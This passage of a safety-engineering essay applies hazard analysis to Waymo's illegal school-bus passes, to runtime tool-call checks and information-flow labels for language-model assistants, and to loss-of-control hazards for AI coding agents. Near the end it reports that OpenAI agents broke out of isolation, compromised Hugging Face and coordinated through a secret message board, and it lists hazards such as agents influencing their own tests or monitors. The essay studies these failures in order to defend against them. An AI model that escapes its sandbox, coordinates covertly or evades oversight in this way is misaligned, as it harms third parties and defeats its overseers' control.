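In Thomas's notation, the unsafe control action is (driving software, provided, drive on, the bus ahead is showing its signals). In the loss scenario, a human whom the design trusts gives wrong feedback, and the software acts on it. The software's process model had been good enough to make the car stop, but the human's answer apparently made the model worse.

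The NTSB has not explained why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been poor or delayed. The question also covered both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" was ambiguous. Four drivers had just gone past, which could have made the signals seem to be off. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, although the NTSB gives only the order of events. If he is right, other drivers' violations contributed to the robotaxi abandoning a correct stop.

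The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. "Human error" would also be an incomplete explanation, because people make mistakes and this design let one wrong answer release a car that had stopped correctly. In a fault tree, that answer would be a minimal cut set with a single event, given that the car had sent a request for help.

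Even careful remote assistants would make such mistakes regularly in a large fleet. If the cars met 4,000 stopped school buses a week, asked for help at 1% of them, and were wrongly told to proceed in 1% of the answers, there would be about one such error every two and a half weeks. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to obtain. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a Senate report that accuses driverless-car companies of hiding how much they rely on remote operators.

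A safer design would let the assistant keep a car stopped, but not release it while the car's cameras still detect an extended stop arm. Some cars would wait too long at a bus with a broken arm, and a second assistant could handle those cases. Waiting does little harm, since most buses leave within a minute or two.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this part of the design 40 days earlier, on 3 December. The first item in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers the role of remote assistance and the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. Waymo had until 20 January to answer.

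### What the recall did not settle

The recall dealt with one loss scenario, but cars can violate the same constraint in several ways:

| Loss scenario | Evidence | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates that the car is blocking the bus | Waymo's recall report | Give staying stopped priority (done) |
| The software misreads the bus's lights | Only a suspicion, based on later tests | Test with many makes of bus |
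| A remote assistant wrongly reports that the signals are off | The NTSB's account | Don't let an answer override an extended stop arm |

The suspicion about the lights comes from tests Waymo ran in December, when it brought two cars to a school district parking lot and spent four hours testing them with seven buses from different manufacturers. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company wanted data on various light patterns and conditions. Waymo would have had little reason to collect this data if the rule about priority vehicles had been the only problem. According to Ekbatani, the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the tests.

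The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and later expanded it to include a 25 March incident in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can press for a recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 update was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete.

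This is surprising, because the Austin district reported 19 passes by 20 November 2025 and only five more by mid-January. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents that are not in the district's count. Nobody outside the agency can check, because it treats its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If this holds for Austin, it is good evidence of improvement there, because the old rate would have produced around 30 passes in the about 20 school weeks between late March and early November. But a pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. The first event in Waymo's own chronology,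 on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

Investigators are assessing whether the 2025 update had any effect, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Neither agency has published a finding on why the passes continued, and the NTSB has not issued its recommendations.

### A good average and a repeated violation

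Waymo's main defence is its overall record. Its chief safety officer said the cars had one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company also claims 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*, Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do.

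The crash figures are Waymo's own, but if they are right, they matter a great deal, because anyone deciding whether a city should have robotaxis at all should care about the total number of people they injure. A reader replying to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* makes this argument, asking whether fewer deaths overall would be worth a higher risk in some rare situations.

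However, an average is weak evidence about a rare situation, because it includes millions of miles driven with no school bus nearby. It also combines different versions of the software. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release that caused the recall, so data from those miles could not have revealed the new behaviour.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence too. By the rule used for the Therac-25's test hours, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per pass. Waymo points out in its recall report that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but a child can appear too late for any car to stop. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from behind a parked car. According to Waymo, Shepardson reports,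 the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. No school bus was involved, but the law requires cars to stay stopped at school buses so that a child's safety doesn't depend on whether a car can brake in time.

The claim about school buses in particular is doubtful, at least for autumn 2025. Ekbatani reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, nearly all by human drivers. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would have added about 54 over a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. Its cars were better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met those buses, which is a large share for a robotaxi fleet in a large city. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse.

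Koopman also remarks that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fleet drives as much as thousands of people. Koopman notes that only about 2% of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend, so a ticket or a more careful habit usually prevents another violation. Unlike those drivers, the cars in a fleet share one set of software, so when the fleet repeats a violation after a fix, the cause is probably still present in every car.

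### Missing hazards and missing enforcement

The anti-theft devices that blocked the ferries in Washington state were an unidentified hazard. Nobody had thought of cars that move with their engines off, so there was no constraint to violate. For school buses, the constraint existed in law and in Waymo's software, but nothing ensured it held when a prediction or an assistant was wrong.

An unidentified hazard and an unenforced constraint need different remedies. To find an unidentified hazard, analysts have to look beyond their model, for instance by asking who else uses the road or the ferry. Waymo already had a rule against passing stopped school buses, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped. It needed to find the ways its cars could break that rule, and it needed a way to keep them from passing stopped school buses until it had fixed those faults.

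The distinction between failing to identify a constraint and failing to enforce it is less sharp at the level of loss scenarios. A known constraint often goes unenforced because of an unidentified loss scenario, such as the conflict between stopping for a bus and making way for it. Waymo's analysts may have overlooked that conflict, or they may have assumed the software would never register both conditions at once.

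A known constraint is useful because people can count violations before anyone is hurt. The Austin school district knew to look for vehicles passing stopped buses, so its cameras could record every pass. Cameras could not have counted violations of a rule about ferries, because nobody had written one.

The count is useful only if somebody acts on it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo refused. One argument for refusing is that people would have made some of those trips in human-driven cars, which by Waymo's figures injure more pedestrians. But Koopman lists other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

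Waymo has restricted its operating domain in other cases. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits in 2026 as an interim remedy because its software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, whereas it believed it had already fixed the school bus problem.

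A rule set in advance would make the decision depend less on that belief. For example, the cars could drive in school hours only with a safety driver until two school weeks went by without the driver having to prevent a pass. If the old rate of 1.5 passes a week still held, the probability of two weeks without one would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The pass on 1 December came exactly two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. Because Thanksgiving fell in between, two full school weeks had not yet gone by, and the rule would still have required a safety driver in the car.

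## Language-model assistants with tools: constraints checked by ordinary software

Waymo's software contained the rule about school buses, but no separate check held a car back when a prediction or a remote assistant was wrong. A language-model assistant is easier to restrain in one respect, because it acts through tools, such as an email program, and ordinary software can inspect each tool request before carrying it out. But hazard analysis of language models did not start with such checks.

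### How OpenAI rated the hazards of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained on public GitHub code to write programs. OpenAI first summarised its hazard analysis of Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the full method.

Analysts usually know roughly what their machine can do. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It also did badly at programs whose parts run at the same time, the kind of program that had the race condition in the Therac-25.

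The team then looked for hazards in six areas, from the model's applications to its economic and environmental effects. It defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf and colleagues published three examples:

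| Hazard | Rating | Main controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapons system | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | 2B | Code analysis tools, targeted training | 2C |

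A rating of 2B means "stop operations and rectify immediately", while senior managers may accept a 2C, so the controls made just enough difference to permit a release. But Khlaaf and colleagues write that how much each control helps is still an open question, so the improved ratings are estimates.

In the weapons example, the limit on requests oddly improved the severity rating, though it would slow down the builder of a weapon without making the weapon less deadly. The change from 1E to 3E also had no practical effect, because both ratings fall into the class "acceptable with management review". The probability rating, E, depended on Codex being too weak to write such software. It could become wrong with the next model, which is why Khlaaf and colleagues recommend continuous testing.

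Their published examples go straight from hazards to controls without stating a constraint, which makes it hard to tell when a control is good enough. "Block harmful outputs", for example, describes an activity but doesn't specify what must be true once the block is in place, as a constraint would.

OpenAI published the summary partly to encourage other researchers to analyse the impact of their models. Four years later, the practice had not spread far. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), most studies outside fields such as self-driving cars only discussed how one might apply hazard analysis to machine learning. Developers found the analysis slow and often lacked the expertise to do it.

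### A trail guide with 1,159 hazards

Hong and colleagues treat the learned model as an unreliable component and put controllers around it. They count anything that enforces a constraint as a controller, including a check on the output, a human supervisor or a regulation. Developers derive losses, hazards and constraints much as in STPA, and each constraint they choose to address needs at least one controller. The controller may prevent the hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the damage.

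The paper analyzes one system, an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o at every step. The analysis produced 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model also suggested 10 to 15 controllers for each hazard.

The results were uneven. "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions" is a real hazard, and the researchers say they would not have thought of it without the analysis. But "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, which would not count as a hazard under the STPA handbook. The researchers then developed controllers for only three of the 50 hazards, leaving out the dangerous trails. The three were poor personalisation, the missing dashboard,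 and users' inability to withdraw consent.

The second pass, in which the researchers applied STPA's questions to the new controllers, is more useful. A dashboard helps only if somebody looks at it, so they added automatic alerts, a procedure for getting rid of false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

This was a position paper with one example. Hong and colleagues did not compare developers who used the method with those who didn't, or count the hazards it missed. They showed that the process takes little effort and produces ideas, but not whether it makes an application safer.

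### From a private appointment to a rule about email

A dashboard can reveal a leak only after an assistant has sent the message, when it is too late to take it back. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to derive constraints that software outside the model enforces before each tool call.

Their example is a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the notification to colleagues reveals the appointment, even though there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

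The analysis leads to a requirement that notifications contain no private information unless the user has authorised it. Software cannot check this if it has to understand the text to tell what is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore specify that all details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, and that anything derived from private information is at least as private. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its details must not appear in an email to him. The software can determine this from the list of attendees, without judging whether the event's title is embarrassing.

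Attendees must also hear about changes promptly. Doshi and colleagues turn this requirement into a rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change. Their proposed software would block some sequences of tool calls, require others, allow harmless ones automatically, and ask the user about the rest.

Blocking alone cannot enforce the rule about notifications. Software can block all other actions until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the model write them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a related result for payments. A check that only allows or blocks actions in advance cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, unless it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed. A simple solution is to have an ordinary program send a standard notification.

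As with the train doors, the two rules can also conflict and leave no permitted action, even though each is reasonable. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the assistant has listed the events. But the assistant has to list events to find a clash, so under this policy it could never tell anyone about a change.

The software also needs labels showing which data are confidential, what each tool can do and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues want to make such labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes existing annotations as hints that programs should distrust by default. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026.

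To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the assistant in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for violations. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length, and harmless sequences remained possible. This result applies only to the logical model. The test included no language model or working calendar, and the software to intercept real tool calls was planned but not yet built.

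*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) points out that the approach requires developers to list hazards at design time. Its alternative is to check each proposed action against policies and the current state of the system. That helps when the right decision depends on recent events, but someone still has to write the policies.

### Tests with working assistants

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, did put checks around working assistants. It used benchmarks for airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant, and a medical-records assistant.

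The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. They obtained 50 rules directly and 38 through an automated STPA. The STPA tool had generated 5,138 requirements, which the team reduced by random sampling and merging. The 38 rules therefore show what kind of constraint STPA produces, but the reduction could easily have removed the rules for a serious hazard.

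Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%) across the three benchmarks. For medical records, it could enforce only 34 of 57. Most checks were simple, such as comparing a customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. Only five of the 93 requirements needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of data, the two kinds of rule that Doshi and colleagues emphasise.

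| Assistant | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero, which was certain in advance because the researchers used the same checks to block violations and to count them. The success rates are more informative, since the checks could have made the assistants less useful. Instead, success rose in every row, although the airline differences could be due to chance. Success probably rose because a blocked call returned an explanation, so the assistant could try something else.

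Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may violate fewer rules. But the assistants had all the rules in their instructions and still broke them. Without checks, the medical assistant violated a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate it.

The medical test covered 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. One other rule was already in place, and the remaining ten required medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A doctor or pharmacist would have to supply that information before code could check doses against it.

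*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a check written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The check uses the database, earlier actions and the user's authorisation to decide whether a tool call may proceed. A proof guarantees that it admits only calls the policy allows, but does not guarantee that the policy itself is sound.

### Medical notes and calendar invitations

Suppose a doctor, Dr Lee, has an assistant that reads patients' notes, looks up free appointments and sends calendar invitations. Ana is one of the patients. The analysis for one loss might look like this:

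- Loss: someone learns a patient's medical information without being entitled to it.
- Hazard: an invitation contains information from a patient's notes and is open to someone who may not read them.
- Unsafe control action: the assistant sends an invitation that draws on a patient's notes to someone who may not read them.
- Constraint: every guest must be allowed to read everything the invitation draws on.
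- Data labels: Ana and Dr Lee may read Ana's notes. Ana, Dr Lee and the receptionist may read the list of free appointments.
- Check before sending: ordinary software compares the guest list with the label on the invitation.

The label on the invitation comes from its sources. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read $x$. If the model wrote the text $y$ from the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then

$$R(y)=R(x_1)\cap\dots\cap R(x_n),$$

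so only people who may read every input may read the result. The software sends the invitation to the guests $G$ only if $G\subseteq R(y)$. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this kind of rule "permitted flow".

It is hard to tell which inputs influenced a sentence that a language model wrote. The cautious solution is to assume that everything in its context, the text it has received so far, did. Once the context includes Ana's notes, only Ana and Dr Lee may receive what the model writes.

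| Invitation | Guests | Result of the check | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discuss positive HIV test, Tuesday, 3 p.m." | Ana, Dr Lee, receptionist | Block | Block |
| "Appointment, Tuesday, 3 p.m., room 4" | Ana, Dr Lee, receptionist | Block | Send |
| "Operation next Tuesday. Keep taking warfarin until then." | Ana, Dr Lee | Send | Block |

The check stops the HIV message however the model words it, and the software needs no information about HIV to do so. It also stops the harmless message about room 4, because the model had read the notes before writing it.

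For the warfarin message, suppose Ana's notes include an instruction to stop taking the drug five days before the operation. Warfarin slows blood clotting, so the message could cause dangerous bleeding. But Ana is allowed to read her notes, so checking the labels would not block the invitation. An analyst could add injury to the list of losses and write a constraint that invitations must agree with the notes, but comparing names would not reveal the contradiction.

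A wrong label can also defeat the check. If the receptionist types "Ana, HIV clinic" into a calendar that all staff may read, the software will let the assistant repeat it to all staff.

### Letting the harmless message through

The clinic could use a fixed form for the message about room 4. The title would always be "Appointment", and the assistant could choose only a time and a room from the list. Because the form has no space for a diagnosis, ordinary software could let the receptionist read the message. Security engineers call this declassification, the deliberate relaxation of a label.

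Somebody has to decide what the form may reveal. If room 4 hosts only the HIV clinic on Tuesdays, the time and place alone reveal that a patient is attending it. The assistant's choices can also reveal information, for example if it invites a specialist nurse only after a positive test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that tracking data without accounting for how they influence a program's choices gives a weaker guarantee of confidentiality.

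Alternatively, Dr Lee could decide whether to approve each blocked invitation. Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to frequent approval requests. A careless click would then disclose a private message, much as a remote assistant's wrong answer allowed a Waymo car to proceed.

The clinic could also give the notes to one agent and the calendar to another. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated such arrangements to study label creep, the spread of sensitive labels to more and more data. In most of their experiments, each task consisted of 20 tool calls divided among 5 to 20 agents. Any agent that received sensitive data counted as sensitive from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that involved a sensitive label.

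Sensitive labels spread less when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. They also spread less when agents could communicate directly, because a coordinator that passes on sensitive data becomes sensitive too. Using more agents also helped, but more agents require more monitoring. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Their measure somewhat overstates how much the labels restrict the system, since a call with a sensitive label may still be allowed, such as an invitation to Ana alone.

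Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced the text and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tests a method for this on a benchmark of injection attacks, in which an attacker uses malicious text in a tool's output to try to take control of an agent. The method removed more label creep than each of the seven methods it was compared with, and the difference was significant for six of them. A rule based on the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls. By the rule of thumb used for the Therac-25's test hours, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

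The estimate comes from a method fitted to data, so it can be wrong. If the method misses the HIV result's influence on an invitation, the check will compare the right names with the wrong label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that express how much information an output carries about its sources, but requires a policy to authorise any relaxation.

### Which constraints need a learned judge

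Ray describes an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must keep transfers to each recipient below a daily cap, send nothing after the user withdraws access, and never email personal data to unapproved recipients. Software can check the first two using amounts, dates and the order of events. The third also requires judging whether a text contains personal data.

In general, a check before each action can enforce a constraint if every violation happens at a definite step and the software has the facts to recognise that step. The examples in this section divide as follows:

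| Constraint | What the decision requires |
|---|---|
| Daily transfers stay below a cap | Amounts and dates |
| Nothing goes out after the user withdraws access | Order of events |
| Customers can cancel only their own tickets | Database entry |
| Every guest may read all sources of an invitation | Correct labels |
| Unlabelled text contains no personal data | Learned judge or a person |
| An invitation agrees with the medical notes | Learned judge or a person |
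| The assistant does not invent facts | Learned judge or a person |

Hong and colleagues found that requirements about tone, invented facts and common sense were hard to enforce with ordinary code. Some requirements to follow a procedure were also hard to enforce this way, although developers can enforce them by dividing the work into separate stages.

Developers can sometimes make a vague constraint testable by changing it. For example, an airline's assistant might be allowed to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but software can't reliably recognise every such request. Hong and colleagues suggest allowing compensation only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can easily check this, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" wouldn't be offered compensation.

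A learned judge can handle both phrasings, but it lets some dangerous messages through and blocks some harmless ones. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 invitations contain dangerous medical instructions, and that the judge misses 10% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then lets 5 dangerous invitations through and blocks 199 harmless ones. A stricter setting lets fewer dangerous invitations through but blocks more harmless ones. Ray shows that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off, which no combination of judges using only that information can beat. Better information can improve the trade-off. For example, the warfarin message alone gives a judge little basis for blocking it, but a judge that also receives the notes can find the contradiction.

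The judge's error rates on ordinary messages may also not hold for messages that an attacker words to fool it. The clinic should therefore let the judge block messages that pass the label check, but not release messages that fail it. The label check then keeps the HIV result private even if the judge classifies the message as harmless. The label check allows the warfarin message, however, so if the judge misses the contradiction, only Dr Lee or Ana can still notice it.

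## A coding agent inside an AI company, and the incidents of summer 2026

The clinic's assistant only sends invitations, and ordinary software can check each one. A coding agent inside an AI company may run commands and change code for hours or days, and it can often read the code of its own safeguards. In June 2026, Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś applied three methods of hazard analysis to such an agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so readers can compare the hazards the paper identified with a real incident.

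### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues constructed a generic AI company from laws and from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their safeguards. They assumed the company already had sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach), automated monitoring of its agents, and human review of new code, and looked for the hazards that remained.

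They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. The AI doesn't have to resist anyone for this to happen, and overworked reviewers could be enough to cause it.

The study lists six losses, all of them to the company: intellectual property, the integrity of safety and ethics policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over its infrastructure or code. Carlucci and colleagues accept that the list appears to understate the stakes, but they leave out losses to society, such as deaths, because including them would have made the analysis too diffuse.

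From these losses they derive eight hazards:

| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The AI has permissions that its task does not require |
| H-2 | AI-written output goes into use without an effective independent check |
| H-3 | Only automated filters handle critical monitoring data before people receive them |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy |
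| H-5 | The AI works on a problem beyond the range validated for it |
| H-6 | The AI works faster than the company can detect problems and intervene |
| H-7 | The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it |
| H-8 | Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version |

The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands, while the engineer and the safety team can both stop the agent.

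### A stop command that comes too late

Inverting H-4 gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The study adds two constraints for when this one is violated. If the model's capabilities or autonomy exceed its safeguards, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards before the model resumes work. Neither the original constraint nor the duty to detect a mismatch can be tested without a measure of capability.

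The safety team's main command is to stop a running copy of the model. Carlucci and colleagues went through the four types of unsafe control action and found that the team might give this command only after the model had produced harmful output. They describe several ways this could happen:

- The team recognises the danger, but the company's approval procedure takes too long.
- The warning sits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team.
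- The team acts quickly, but automated systems have already put the harmful output to use.

Nothing is broken in any of these cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also warns that errors in timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome, because an AI can act faster than the people controlling it.

The study links the late command to H-4 but not to H-6, the hazard about speed, which fits it much better. This is probably an oversight, but an engineer who used the table to find every command that can lead to H-6 would miss this one.

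The constraint for H-6 also needs rewording. It requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity", but a delay and a speed can't be compared. A testable version is

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where the terms on the left are the times the company needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the model, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the problem to the harm. Public documents suggest that human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent finishes a session. If the agent can do harm within ten minutes, even an instant stop button won't help.

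OpenAI has since published a figure for $t_{\text{stop}}$. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the software requests permission from Control Room whenever a job needs output from a model. If Control Room is unavailable, the request is always denied. Thomas recommended the same kind of safe default for the train's platform sensors.

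Stopping a model is faster than detecting a problem or getting a person to review it. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person started to review the alert three minutes later. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the Control Room system stops a model in 35 seconds, and that the monitor, which is itself a model, can also order a stop. This removes the wait for a person, but false alarms will then interrupt harmless work.

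Halting the model's output may not stop programs the agent has already launched, which is one of the study's loss scenarios. For actions that do harm within seconds, a run-time check is better than halting the model because it acts before the action.

### Commands without a named owner

STPA requires a control structure, and AI companies don't publish theirs in full. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for finding gaps in a written description of how a system is supposed to operate. They compiled such a description from the public sources and broke it down into 21 control relationships. For each one, they asked who gives the command, what it acts on and what feedback comes back. They recorded a gap instead of guessing when the sources didn't contain an answer.

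Four commands had no named owner:

- Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access.
- Assess catastrophic risk from internal use of the model, and write the quarterly summaries that California requires.
- Pause or restrict the model if confidence in it drops.
- Report safety incidents to the regulator.

The sources also describe sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone who writes and updates their rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so many small exceptions could weaken these rules without anyone noticing.

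The sources name nobody who can withdraw a model already in use. The study makes a broader claim, that they name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. That is less clear, because the study's own table lists a safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" several things, including the scope of deployment.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in a company's public documents doesn't mean that nobody there does the job. But the company could easily close the gap by naming the person responsible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly closes it. It requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use or from there to release, and it names an advisory group and a board committee. But it says only that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, without specifying when it must.

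### Safeguards that weaken through ordinary use

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for harm that comes from normal variation in people's and machines' work. The analyst describes a system as a set of connected activities, here including coding, code review and monitoring, and asks what happens if several of them are at the worse end of their normal range at once. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

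- **Drift:** Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows.
- **Model replacement:** A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- **Saturation:** The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard for judging its later work.
- **Anchoring:** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code and only checks whether the two agree.

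Drift can greatly increase the number of dangerous changes that get through. If the engineer, the code reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10% of dangerous changes, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If pressure to work faster doubles each miss rate to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. If a common cause of failure then makes all three miss the same 20%, 200 in 1,000 get through.

The study presents these patterns as different in kind from the STPA results, but the two overlap. Its STPA scenarios already include a controller who trusts the agent too much and one who gets used to false alarms. FRAM mainly adds the point that the same pressures can weaken several safeguards at once.

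FRAM also fits this case imperfectly. It is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should go. It assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues also dropped a pattern in which information leaks out as a side effect of ordinary work. They considered it unrealistic given the assumed safeguards, which is reasonable only if those safeguards work as described.

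### No operational data and no ranking

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any of these hazards exists at a particular company. To find out, they would need internal records showing, for example, how many exceptions staff have granted and how long alerts wait for a response. They recommend that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

The researchers also decline to rank the hazards, because any estimate of probability or severity based on public documents would look more precise than it is. This avoids AECL's mistake with the Therac-25, but it leaves a company with eight hazards, 35 types of loss scenario and no advice on where to start. The list may also have gaps. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios, and a second copy of the model sorted them into the 35 types. The researchers note that other analysts might have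 drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was for internal research only, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

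OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published its findings on 26 August. It had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7–13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two organisations' 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board.

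OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

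Anthropic also had incidents that summer, in evaluations it had misconfigured. The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI* mentions them among reports of AI "slipping out of human control".

### Comparing the incidents with the hazard list
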